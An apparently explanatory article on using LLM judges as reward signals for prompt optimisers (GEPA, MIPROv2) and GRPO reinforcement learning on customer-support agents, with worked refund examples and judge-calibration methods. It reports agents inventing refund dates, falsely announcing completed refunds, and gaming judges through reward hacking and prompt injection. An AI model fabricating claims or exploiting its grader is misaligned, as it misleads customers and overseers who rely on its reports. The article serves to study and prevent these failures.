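# Using evaluation judges as reward signals for prompt optimisation and reinforcement learning on deployed AI agents

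## Agents, judges and what it means to optimise a score

An AI agent is a language model that takes several steps, usually with tools, to complete a task for a user. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a database search, a payment system or a web browser. Companies use agents in customer support, software development and office search, and many have a second language model, called a judge, grade the agents' work.

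Engineers can use a judge's grade to improve an agent as well as to describe it. A program can change the agent, run it again and keep the changes that raise the grade. Prompt optimisers such as GEPA change the agent's written instructions, while reinforcement learning (RL) algorithms such as GRPO change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Both methods spare engineers a good deal of trial and error, but they also pass the judge's mistakes on to the agent.

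### A refund agent and its trace

Customer support is a convenient example because researchers have studied it closely. *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used set of test tasks, places agents in a simulated shop and airline, where they handle returns, refunds and changed bookings under written policies. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of a refund for a frustrated customer. The invented case below is similar and uses tools from Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* (2026), which built a simulated support desk for testing judges.

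A customer writes that her new kettle arrived cracked, that this is her second broken delivery of the year, and that she wants a refund. She also asks whether she has to post the kettle back. The agent then takes six steps.

| Step | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | get_customer | Identity confirmed |
| 2 | lookup_order | Kettle, $84, delivered nine days ago |
| 3 | get_policy | Full refund for damaged goods within 30 days; customer keeps the goods |
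| 4 | check_eligibility | Eligible for $84 |
| 5 | issue_refund | $84 refund recorded |
| 6 | reply | Apologises for both deliveries, confirms the $84, promises the money by tomorrow |

A trace is the full record of an agent's run, including its messages, tool calls, tool results and final answer. Some authors call it a "transcript" or "trajectory". Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, if a trace ends with "your flight has been booked", the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

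The shop's judge reads the trace against five criteria and returns this verdict:

| Criterion | Verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Correct amount | Pass | $84 matches the order and the policy |
| Correct procedure | Pass | Eligibility check came before the refund |
| Every question answered | Fail | Nothing about returning the kettle |
| Claims supported by tool results | Pass | Step 5 confirms the refund |
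| Tone | Pass | Warm, acknowledges the earlier problem |

That makes four out of five. The judge caught a real omission, since the policy in step 3 contained the answer to the customer's question. But it missed that the agent made up "by tomorrow". No tool result shows when the money will arrive, so a careful human reader would have failed the reply on the fourth criterion.

### What a judge receives and returns

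Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the whole procedure in one line:

E ← P_LLM(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the item under evaluation, in this case the trace, and C is the text around it. ⊕ means only that the two go into the model together. The model, P_LLM, generates the evaluation E. The most important part of C is the rubric, the written criteria that a judge or a human rater applies. C can also contain a reference answer, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for factual tasks on which the judge's knowledge may be unreliable. In the kettle example, a reference answer would state that the correct refund is $84 and that the customer need not return anything.

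A judge's evaluation can take several forms. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of agents, prompts the judge for a detailed analysis of the trace, followed by a single word, true or false. Other judges give a number, often from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10, or pick the better of two answers, sometimes with a tie allowed. Judges usually give written reasons with the verdict. *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* (Jumani and Meyerzon, 2026) describes Dropbox's judges for Dash, a chat agent that answers employees' questions from company documents. Along with a score and notes on the reasoning, these judges return a failure code such as "stale evidence" or "missing context".

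These forms can give different results. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) put the same questions to two OpenAI models 50 times in each format and found that a judge often picks a winner between two answers even when its average scores for them are nearly the same. A forced choice can suggest a difference in quality that the scores do not support.

An optimiser needs a number, so someone has to decide what number to give each verdict. NVIDIA's *LLM-as-Judge*, a tutorial for its RL software, trains a model to stop refusing harmless requests. The judge ends its analysis with a label for "complied" or "refused", which code converts to a reward of 1.0 or 0.0 respectively. If the code finds neither label, the reward is 0.5. This default is also a design decision, and it means that an answer that prevents the judge from giving a readable verdict gets a higher reward than a plain refusal.

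### Why teams use a model instead of a rule

Ordinary code can grade much of the refund. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that τ-bench counts a task as a success if the final database matches the one correct end state and the agent's replies contain certain required strings. Such checks are cheap to run and give the same answer every time, and both Anthropic and NVIDIA advise teams to prefer them wherever they suffice.

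Rules are not enough when acceptable answers take many forms. A rule can confirm that $84 left the account, but it cannot easily check whether an apology sounds sincere or whether the reply dealt with everything the customer asked. Rules about procedure can also flag legitimate runs, because agents find valid routes that nobody wrote down. Mohammadi tested a rule that required a fixed order of tool calls. It caught all 50 of the faults it was meant to catch and flagged none of the scripted correct runs, but when a real model drove the agent, it also flagged 27 of 47 runs that the main checker had passed.

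Before language models could grade outputs, teams could either pay people to read them or use automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words a text shares with a reference text. Gu and colleagues present the judge as an attempt to combine the breadth of human assessment with the low cost of automatic measures.

The judge is left with questions that are largely matters of taste, such as tone, completeness, and what matters in the case at hand. Competent people disagree about whether the agent should mention an earlier broken delivery or would only annoy the customer further by doing so, and about whether a two-line reply is curt or welcome. Zheng and colleagues (2023), cited in *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support chatbots, found that people comparing two answers agreed with one another about 63% of the time when ties counted as a possible verdict, and about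 81% of the time when they did not. For *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), 20 graduate students compared pairs of answers, with different students seeing the same pair in opposite orders, and the consistency of their verdicts was "far from perfect". A judge for this kind of work has no single correct label to match, so at best it can match a defensible range of human opinion.

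### Why a trace is harder to grade than a reply

Suppose the agent had skipped step 4 and issued the refund without checking eligibility. The customer would have received the same money and the same message, so a judge that reads only the reply could not detect the skipped check.

Mohammadi measured how misleading a judge can look when it sees only the request and the reply. He made 300 faulty runs, each by inserting one fault into a correct run, and mixed them with 100 correct runs. In 200 of the faulty runs, the fault did not change the reply. A mid-sized model acting as this kind of judge flagged between 34% and 76% of these, depending on the type of fault. That looks like partial success, but the model flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because the text it saw was identical. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200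 and none of the 100 correct runs.

The step-by-step judge still made the same mistake as the kettle judge. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to the final message in 50 runs. The judge caught one of the promises in all 8 runs where it appeared, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. These effects were measured on one simulated desk with two small models and artificial faults, so their sizes may differ in other settings. In 60 runs where a model drove the agent, the step-by-step judge caught 6 of the 13 runs that the rules had marked as faulty.

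Agents can also misreport their own work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined runs from an updated version of τ-bench. In 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs, the agent announced a refund or a booking that the database did not contain. Advani then tested whether five judge models, under several different prompts, could tell these false successes from real ones. No combination of model and prompt achieved an AUROC above 0.65. AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspect than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Confident closing language raised the judges' ratings of task completion by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of the actual outcome. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but an agent can easily learn to produce confident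 language.

Conversely, an agent can reach the right end state by the wrong route. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, reviewed runs that τ-bench had scored as successes and found violations, such as misstated policies or skipped rules, in 27% to 78% of them. They used a language model, GPT-5, as the reviewer, so the percentages include its errors, though they also read 131 of the cases themselves.

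Longer traces make all of this worse. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, deals with traces of hundreds of steps. Whether a step was sensible depends on everything before it. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists errors that judges make only with traces: they prefer the longer run, miss calls to tools that do not exist, and miss wrong values in calls to tools that do.

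### Three uses of one score

True quality is what the team wants from the agent. Nobody observes it directly, so teams estimate it from human ratings or from real outcomes that do not depend on the judge, such as whether customers had to write in again. These estimates are slow and expensive to obtain. Anthropic says an A/B test, which gives two versions of an agent to different groups of real users, takes days or weeks. A judge's score is available within minutes, and it is called a proxy score when it is used in place of true quality.

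A team can report quality by averaging the proxy score over last week's traces. An engineer can use the score to choose between two versions of the instructions, reading the traces where the versions differ. A program can also use it as the target of an automatic search, generating many versions, most of which no person reads, and keeping those that score best.

The judge's mistake about invented dates has a different effect in each case. Suppose 4% of the refund agent's replies promise a date without any basis, and the judge passes them all. The weekly report then overstates the share of acceptable replies by at most four percentage points, and the week-to-week trend remains usable as long as the 4% holds steady. An engineer comparing two versions might be misled if one of them promised dates more often, but she would probably notice while reading the replies. If an optimiser tries the instruction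 "tell the customer exactly when the money will arrive", replies sound more helpful, the judge's marks for tone go up, and its marks for supported claims do not go down. The optimiser therefore keeps the instruction, and almost every reply now contains a made-up date. The judge is as accurate on any given reply as it was before, but the agent now produces the kind of reply it gets wrong much more often.

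Even picking one answer from several demands more of a judge than estimating an average does. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all the answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But using those scores to pick the best answer to each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picking would have given. Most of the agreement was about which prompts tend to get good answers, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27, and the judge gave two answers the same score about two-thirds of the time.

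Better judges narrow the gap. Landesberg compared five models as judges on a smaller sample, and selecting answers with them achieved between 19% and 69% of the possible improvement, with GPT-5.2 the highest. However, he tested only a single choice among fixed answers, whereas a prompt optimiser or an RL run chooses repeatedly, from candidates that change in response to the judge's earlier judgements.

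### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the proxy score by exploiting its errors, without improving true quality. The agent doesn't have to intend this, because the search keeps whatever scores well, whether for good or bad reasons. If the search continues, it can reach overoptimisation, where the proxy score still rises while true quality falls.

Some forms are crude. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models against judges and had to add rules to its judge prompts after preliminary experiments produced adversarial outputs such as prompt injection, which is text meant to give the judge instructions. The kettle agent's promised date is milder and harder to spot because it reads like good service.

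Graders written in ordinary code can go wrong in the same way. Anthropic recounts that METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found misconfigured tasks in its own benchmark. The instructions asked the agent to reach a certain score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it, so models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them. In a benchmark, this error distorts the results until someone corrects it, but a model trained with the same grader as its reward would have learned to disregard its instructions.

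## How a judge's score changes a prompt or a model

GEPA passes the judge's scores and written reasons to a language model, which rewrites the agent's instructions. GRPO uses only the scores, and trains the agent's model to make runs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

### One round of GEPA

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimiser that keeps a pool of candidate prompts, starting with only the team's own. It divides the example requests into two sets. It learns from failures on one set and uses the other, the selection set, to decide which prompts to keep.

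Suppose the shop's prompt is "Help the customer, follow the refund policy and be polite." One round could go like this:

1. GEPA picks a prompt from the pool and runs the agent on a small batch of requests: the cracked kettle, a late parcel and a jacket in the wrong size.
2. The judge grades the three traces. The kettle gets 0.8 because the reply omits whether to return it. The parcel also gets 0.8, because the customer asked about the delivery fee and got no answer. The jacket gets 1.0, so the average is 0.87.
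3. Another language model reads the prompt, the traces, the scores and the judge's reasons. It concludes that the agent deals with the main request and overlooks the second question. It adds a sentence to the prompt: "Before you reply, list every question the customer asked and answer each one from the policy."
4. GEPA runs the same three requests with the new prompt. The kettle rises to 1.0 and the other two stay where they were, for an average of 0.93.
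5. Since the average went up, GEPA adds the new prompt to the pool and runs it on the whole selection set. If the average had not gone up, GEPA would have thrown the prompt away.

The judge's reasons matter most in step 3. The rewriting model could not work out from a score of 0.8 alone which of the five criteria failed, so Agrawal and colleagues have the scoring function also return text, such as a compiler's error message or the list of failed criteria. They also suggest adding explanations written by human graders where a team has them. But a judge's bad reasoning can go straight into the prompt. If the judge praised one reply for "giving the customer a firm date", the rewriting model could easily turn that into an instruction to give firm dates.

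Some agents have several prompts, for example one for searching the policy and one for writing the reply. GEPA edits them in turn, one per round. An optional step called Merge combines the best prompts from two separate lines of edits.

### Choosing which prompts to keep

An optimiser could simply edit its best prompt over and over. Agrawal and colleagues found that this tends to get stuck: the search finds one good idea, fails to improve on it and uses up its budget. GEPA avoids this by looking at each request in the selection set separately. Here is an invented pool of four prompts with the judge's scores on four requests:

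| Prompt | Broken lamp | Late parcel | Expired deadline | Third complaint | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: original | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| B: answer every question | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| C: say exactly when the money will arrive | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| D: apologise at length | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

GEPA first finds the top-scoring prompts on each request. B and D tie on the lamp, C leads on the parcel and the third complaint, and A leads on the expired deadline. GEPA then drops D, because B does at least as well on every request and better on the parcel. The remaining prompts form a Pareto frontier, meaning that none of them does at least as well as another on every request and better on at least one.

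GEPA picks the next prompt to edit at random from this frontier, and each prompt's chance is proportional to the number of requests it scores highest on. C therefore has a chance of one half, and A and B have one quarter each. The original prompt has the lowest average score but can still be picked, because it handles expired deadlines best and a later edit might build on that. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests on four tasks, this rule gave about twice the improvement of always editing the best prompt.

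When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection set. In this example, it returns C, whose invented dates the judge accepts. Keeping a varied pool helps the search find more ideas, but it doesn't protect against the judge's errors, because the same judge produces every score in the table. One undeserved top score on a single request may even be enough to keep a prompt on the frontier.

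### MIPROv2

MIPROv2 is an older optimiser that searches over worked examples as well as instructions. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan et al., 2024) introduced the method as MIPRO. It first runs the agent on training requests and saves the traces that score above a threshold as examples for the prompt. A language model then drafts a set of instructions from a summary of the data and of the program. The rest of the search only combines these instructions with sets of the saved examples. It tests combinations on small batches, and a statistical model uses the results to predict which ones are worth trying next. Now and then it tests the leading combinations on all the training data.

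MIPROv2 drafts its instructions in advance, so it cannot respond to a failure by writing a better instruction, as GEPA does in step 3. It also uses only the judge's numerical score. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that good examples helped more than good instructions on most of their seven tasks. They also found that instructions mattered most on tasks with conditional rules that a few examples could not convey, and such rules are common in refund policies.

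The judge's errors can enter a MIPROv2 prompt especially directly, because traces that the judge scores highly enough can be included as examples. With a threshold of 0.8, the original kettle trace would qualify, and the agent would from then on see "the money will arrive by tomorrow" in an example of a good answer.

### GRPO: from scores to weights

Researchers at DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in 2024 to train DeepSeekMath, a language model for mathematics. In RL, the policy is the model being trained, seen as a distribution over outputs for each input. GRPO builds on an earlier method, PPO, which trains a second network to estimate how well a run should score, then checks whether the actual score was better or worse. GRPO drops this network and instead compares several runs of the same request with one another. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative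 Techniques* (2025) explains that dropping the network saves a good deal of memory.

For the kettle, the agent might attempt the refund eight times, each time from the same starting point in a copy of the shop's systems. The model picks its words partly at random, so the eight traces differ. The judge gives each trace a reward r, and GRPO computes an advantage for each:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

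G is the group size, here eight, and std is the standard deviation of the rewards. If a trace has a positive advantage, the update raises the probability of the tokens (words and pieces of words) that the model wrote in it, and lowers that probability if the advantage is negative.

Suppose the judge only accepts or rejects, so each reward is 1 or 0, and it accepts one of the eight traces. The mean is 0.125 and the sample standard deviation is about 0.354. The accepted trace gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.354, or about 2.47, and each rejected trace gets about −0.35. If the judge accepts six, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.463, so each accepted trace gets only about 0.54.

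| Accepted out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted trace | Advantage of each rejected trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

In the first and last rows all the rewards are equal, so the formula would divide zero by zero. *OR Else* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to add a small constant to the standard deviation. Every advantage is then zero, so the group's rewards have no effect on the model. This is also why AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* recommends ordinary training on examples first if rewards are consistently zero, and suggests that RL may be unnecessary if they already exceed 95%.

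Some software uses the population standard deviation, which divides by eight rather than seven and gives 2.65 and 0.58 instead of 2.47 and 0.54.

### What one wrong acceptance does

The formula gives its largest push to a rare success. This makes sense if the success is real, because a model can learn a lot from the one time it solved a hard task, but a failed attempt that the judge accepts by mistake gets the same push.

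Suppose a customer asks when her refund will arrive, and the agent has no tool that can look up the date. Seven of the eight sampled replies avoid the question, and the judge fails them for not answering it. The eighth promises the money by tomorrow, and the judge passes it. That reply gets an advantage of 2.47 and is the only one the update makes more likely. Now suppose the request is easy, and the judge wrongly passes one bad reply, correctly passes six good ones and fails the eighth. All seven passing replies would then get an advantage of 0.35.

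Even a judge with a low error rate can cause this problem. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad replies and its mistakes are independent, it has a 34% chance of accepting at least one of eight bad replies to a request. When it rejects all eight, the group contributes nothing to training. So on requests that the agent cannot yet handle at all, training encourages only replies that the judge wrongly accepted. The table is symmetrical, so if the judge wrongly rejects one of eight good replies, training discourages that reply as strongly as it encourages a single wrongly accepted reply among eight bad ones.

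Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. The single accepted trace then gets 0.875 and each of the six gets 0.25, so the rare one gets 3.5 times the push instead of about 4.6 times. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out a drawback, that training then gives less weight to hard questions with a few correct answers, which may be the most instructive ones.

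Standard GRPO also gives every token in a trace the same advantage. In a kettle trace that the judge accepts, training reinforces the words "by tomorrow" as much as the correct refund call. A variant called process supervision also scores intermediate steps, so the phrase and the call can get different advantages, but only if the judge can distinguish good steps from bad ones.

### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

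GRPO has two brakes. The first, called clipping, limits each update. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a study of models that use tools to solve mathematical problems, writes the quantity to maximise for each token as:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

A is the advantage, and ρ is the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. With ε at 0.2, if a token in an accepted trace starts with a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 adds nothing more to the objective. The next round sets the limit from the new probability, so clipping slows the change in the model without limiting the total change over many rounds.

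The second brake does limit the distance. It is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how differently two models distribute probability over their outputs:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), over outputs y drawn from π

π is the model in training and π_ref is a reference model, usually the model as it was before RL. The divergence is zero if the two are identical and grows as π comes to favour outputs that π_ref rarely produced. Leaving aside clipping and the division by the standard deviation, training then aims for the highest value of:

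average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

β sets the price of moving away. *Part I* (2025), a study of RL techniques for reasoning models, notes that GRPO puts this penalty directly into the training loss, whereas other methods subtract it from the reward.

Suppose that 4% of the agent's replies initially promise a date, and that a promise adds 0.2 to the judge's score and changes nothing else. The best compromise between score and penalty multiplies the odds of a promise by e^(0.2/β). The share of replies with a promise then rises to about 10% if β is 0.2, 24% if β is 0.1 and 86% if β is 0.04. Without any penalty, every reply would contain a promise.

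The penalty applies to good habits too. If answering every question also adds 0.2 to the score, its odds rise by the same factor. A team that raises β to limit the effect of the judge's mistakes therefore gives up some of the improvement it wanted.

Some studies, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO*, drop the penalty altogether. That study's rewards came from a rule that checked answers against known solutions. Dropping the penalty is riskier when a judge supplies the reward, because the penalty no longer limits how far training can move the model towards outputs the judge wrongly scores highly.

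### Where the judge sits in a training system

The judge runs inside the part of the system that computes rewards. NVIDIA's NeMo Gym, which manages agents' runs during RL, has one server that runs the agent and another that executes its tools and tracks the state of the environment, such as the shop's order database. When a run ends, the second server calls a function named verify(), which fills in the judge's prompt, sends it to the judge, reads the verdict and returns a number. The training algorithm receives only this number, so engineers can replace a rule with a judge, or one judge with another, without changing the algorithm.

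Small choices in verify() determine what the agent learns. In NVIDIA's example about needless refusals, verify() gives the judge the request and the agent's last message. That is enough for refusals, but for the refund agent it would also have to pass on the tool calls. The example code also accepts the first verdict label in the judge's text. If the label for "complied" appears in the judge's reasoning before a final verdict of "refused", the answer gets a reward of 1.0.

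NVIDIA describes variants for other kinds of task. One calls the judge separately for each rubric item. Another can judge a pair of texts again in reverse order, to catch a judge that favours a text because of its position.

### Scoring traces against each other

A judge that grades one trace at a time often gives several traces the same score, and GRPO learns nothing from a group whose scores are all the same. OpenPipe's *RULER*, a reward function for training agents, instead shows the judge the whole group at once. The judge reads, say, four attempts at the kettle refund, along with the agent's instructions, which state its goal. It gives each attempt a score from 0 to 1 with a short explanation, and GRPO uses the scores directly as rewards. OpenPipe recommends groups of four to eight, because a very large group can confuse the judge.

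The idea is that comparing attempts is easier than grading each one on its own. Two refund traces might both deserve "good" when graded separately, but comparing them can show that only one includes an answer to the question about returning the kettle.

GRPO normalises the scores within each group, which removes their overall level and spread but keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between them. OpenPipe's claim that only the ranking matters is therefore not quite right. In OpenPipe's example, the judge scores three jokes 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which gives advantages of 1, 0 and −1. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 keep the same order but give 0.69, 0.46 and −1.15. If the judge finds three traces almost equal and scores them 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48, the advantages are again 1, 0 and −1. A difference that may be only noise then has the same effect as the difference between a good joke and no joke.

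When every attempt in a group is bad, a strict pass/fail judge fails them all and the group has no effect on training, but a judge that scores attempts against each other will usually rank one highest, and training makes that one more likely. This may help an agent that is still far from succeeding, since the least bad attempt can be a step forward, but it can also give positive rewards to replies that no customer should receive. Because the judge compares attempts only within their own group, a rising average score is weak evidence that the agent has improved.

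OpenPipe advertises that RULER needs no labelled data. That makes it quick to set up, but it lets a team start training without checking the judge against human judgements. Teams can add their own reward to the judge's score. For the refund agent, an obvious choice would be a rule that checks the amount paid.

### Prompts and weights compared

The run counts in this table come from Agrawal and colleagues, who compared the two methods on six tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model.

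| | GEPA | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Written instructions | Model weights |
| What it uses from the judge | Scores and reasons | Scores |
| Runs per task | 1,839 to 7,051 | 24,000 |
| Access needed | Permission to send the model a prompt | Permission to train the model |
| Usual limit on the change | Size of the edits | Clipping and KL penalty |
| How to review it | Read the new text and test the agent | Test the agent |
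| How to undo it | Restore the old text | Restore the old weights |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on average in that comparison, but GEPA's developers ran it, and most of the tasks were ones such as mathematics and question answering, where code can check much of the result. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites other studies in which the better method depended on the task. GEPA needed fewer runs because its rewriting model can read a long trace and work out what went wrong, whereas GRPO reduces the trace to one number. GEPA used most of its runs to choose between prompts and needed only 79 to 737 training runs to find its best ones.

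The judge also has to grade each run. If it makes one call for each of five criteria, 24,000 runs take 120,000 calls, compared with about 35,000 for the longest GEPA search. Ranking the runs in groups of eight would take only 3,000 calls, but each call would have to include eight traces, which is a lot of text if the agent works in many steps.

Many companies build agents on models whose weights they cannot see or train, so they can change only the prompt. A prompt can also remain useful after a team switches models. Agrawal and colleagues took prompts written for Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini, where the prompts still improved the average score by nine points. A team that trained its old model's weights has to train again after switching.

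A prompt is also easier to read than a model's weights, which nobody can check by eye for details picked up from training questions. In one of Agrawal and colleagues' tasks, GEPA turned a one-line instruction for writing search queries into a long guide, which included the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011 as an example. A reviewer can see at once that this detail probably came from a training question and decide whether to keep it.

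But reading a prompt does not always reveal its effects. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking instructions that lowered accuracy. The resulting prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to a normal request for a final answer in a fixed format. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition, fell from 76% to 10% because the model ended most answers with the format's placeholder instead of an answer.

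Wahi concludes that limiting the size of an edit cannot replace a KL penalty. A one-line edit can change an agent's behaviour far more than a long addition, whereas a KL penalty acts on the behaviour directly. Size limits are still useful because they keep prompts short enough for people to review. At Dropbox, for instance, Jumani and Meyerzon's team restricts most edits to small, targeted changes, and before any launch it replays past internal chats with the new prompt to see how the agent behaves.

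### Hosted services in late 2026

Teams without their own training hardware can rent RL as a service, but one of the best-known options, OpenAI's fine-tuning platform, is closing. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, OpenAI closed the platform to new customers on May 7, 2026, and will stop accepting new training jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027. RL on the platform may end sooner, because OpenAI plans to retire o4-mini on October 23, 2026, and a user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* says it is the only model the platform offers for RL.

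Amazon and Microsoft still offered RL with model graders in mid-2026. Amazon Bedrock used GRPO to train Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and two open models, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B, with rewards from either custom code or a judge. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists o4-mini for all customers and GPT-5 by invitation. Microsoft automatically pauses a job when training and grading have cost a total of $5,000, but customers can resume it.

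Other companies rent out the hardware and let customers write more of the training program themselves, including the reward. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (October 2026) describes one such service, and Together AI's *Together Post-Training* describes another. Snowflake's *Cortex Training* presents a third, in public preview, as a way to train open models on a company's own data and agent traces. Weights & Biases' *RULER* announces that the company's hosted RL service includes OpenPipe's group-scoring method.

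A provider can also retire a hosted grader. Microsoft (2026) added three GPT-4.1 models as graders in April, and by June its retirement schedule listed all three for October 14. Changing judges between training runs changes the reward, so a team that has to do this should compare the new judge with human labels before relying on it.

AWS and Microsoft both advise customers to watch the reward on training examples and on a separate validation set. Microsoft treats a large gap between the two as a possible sign of reward hacking. A gap can show that the model has learned quirks of the training examples, but the same grader usually scores both sets, so a flaw in the grader may not produce a gap. If the grader accepts invented refund dates, a model that learns to invent them raises its reward on both sets.

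## Measurement studies: how well a judge agrees with people

A measured judge is one that a team has compared with human labels on examples held out from tuning. The comparison takes a few hundred labels and shows how often the judge agrees with people overall, how often it rejects good work, and how often it accepts bad work. If the judge will guide an optimiser, wrong acceptances matter most because reward hacking exploits them.

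### Labelling, splitting and tuning

The team first samples traces at random from real use. Hand-picked or invented traces contain a different mix of mistakes, and a judge that does well on them can do much worse on other traces. In one field report, discussed later, a judge's agreement with people fell from 80% to 51.9% on wider data.

People who know the work then label each trace without seeing the judge's verdict. *Judge the Judge* (Mabrouk, 2026), a workshop that builds a judge for τ-bench's airline agent, suggests that they first read traces and write down what went wrong in their own words. Mabrouk sorted such comments into four kinds of error: policy breaches, poor style, missing information and wrong tool calls. He recommends a separate pass/fail judge for each, partly because even two people struggle to agree on a score from 1 to 5. He also asks for a written reason with every label,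 which GEPA can use when it rewrites the judge's prompt.

Next, the team splits the labels into one part for tuning the judge and a test part kept for the final measurement. All traces of the same task belong in the same part. Mabrouk's data contained repeated runs of the same tasks, so he split it by task, with 480 traces for tuning and 112 for testing. If he had split it by trace, the judge's prompt could have picked up details of particular tasks, and the judge could have done well on the test without getting any better at judging new tasks.

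Tuning a judge with GEPA works like tuning an agent, except that the goal is to match human labels. In Mabrouk's workshop, the judge's accuracy on the test set rose from 61% to 74%, after several failed attempts and two or three hundred dollars of model calls. AI generated his labels from τ-bench's own data, so the result shows that GEPA can teach a judge part of a complicated policy, but not how closely the judge would match people.

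### Dropbox's relevance judge

*How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* (Wang and Meyerzon, 2026) describes how Dropbox tuned a judge against human labels. The judge rates how relevant a document is to a search query, from 1 to 5. Human raters score the same pairs and add a short explanation. Dropbox measures the judge's error as the average squared gap between the two scores, scaled to run from 0 (perfect agreement) to 100. Because the gaps are squared, a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap.

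The company's best judge ran on OpenAI's o3, which was too expensive for the number of documents it needed to score. The same hand-written prompt worked less well on gpt-oss-120b, a cheaper open model, so the team used GEPA to rewrite it. The best rewrite reduced the error by 45%, from 8.83 to 4.86. If an error of 100 means being off by four points on every document, the typical error fell from about 1.2 points to 0.9.

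Wang and Meyerzon do not say whether GEPA had access to the ratings behind these figures during optimisation. This matters because their early optimised prompts contained keywords, user names and whole phrases copied from the tuning documents, which improved scores only on those documents. The team had to forbid such copying. It also had to stop the optimiser from changing the task itself, for example by replacing the 1-to-5 scale with a 1-to-3 scale.

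Dropbox's test of a much smaller model, gemma-3-12b, shows that an error figure can improve for reasons unrelated to judgement. MIPROv2 reduced this model's error from 46.88 to 17.26. But Dropbox counts any answer its software cannot read as completely wrong, and the number of unreadable answers fell from 358 to 9 out of 856. If each unreadable answer counts as an error of 100, that fall alone would lower the error by about 41 points, which is more than the whole improvement.

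### Agreement, kappa and error rates

Suppose the shop from the earlier examples has tuned its judge and now compares it with human labels on 200 test traces:

| | Humans pass | Humans fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 130 | 20 | 150 |
| Judge fails | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Agreement is the share of traces on which the two verdicts match, here (130 + 40) / 200, or 85%. People passed 140 of the 200 traces, so a judge that passed every trace would reach 70%, which makes 85% less impressive than it sounds. Mabrouk's first judge called almost every trace compliant and still had an accuracy of 61%.

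Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance alone would produce. Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, who set minimum human-agreement thresholds at the bank Nubank before trusting a judge, give the formula as:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, people pass 70% of traces and the judge passes 75%. If the verdicts were unrelated, both would pass 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of traces and both would fail 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5%, so p_e is 0.60. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 0.625. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

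Neither number shows which kind of mistake the judge makes. For that, the team needs two rates:

- The true-positive rate is the share of good traces that the judge passes: 130 / 140, or 92.9%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of bad traces that the judge passes: 20 / 60, or 33.3%.

So a judge with 85% agreement accepts one bad trace in three. If its mistakes are independent, then as a GRPO reward it would have a 96% chance of accepting at least one of eight bad attempts at the same request.

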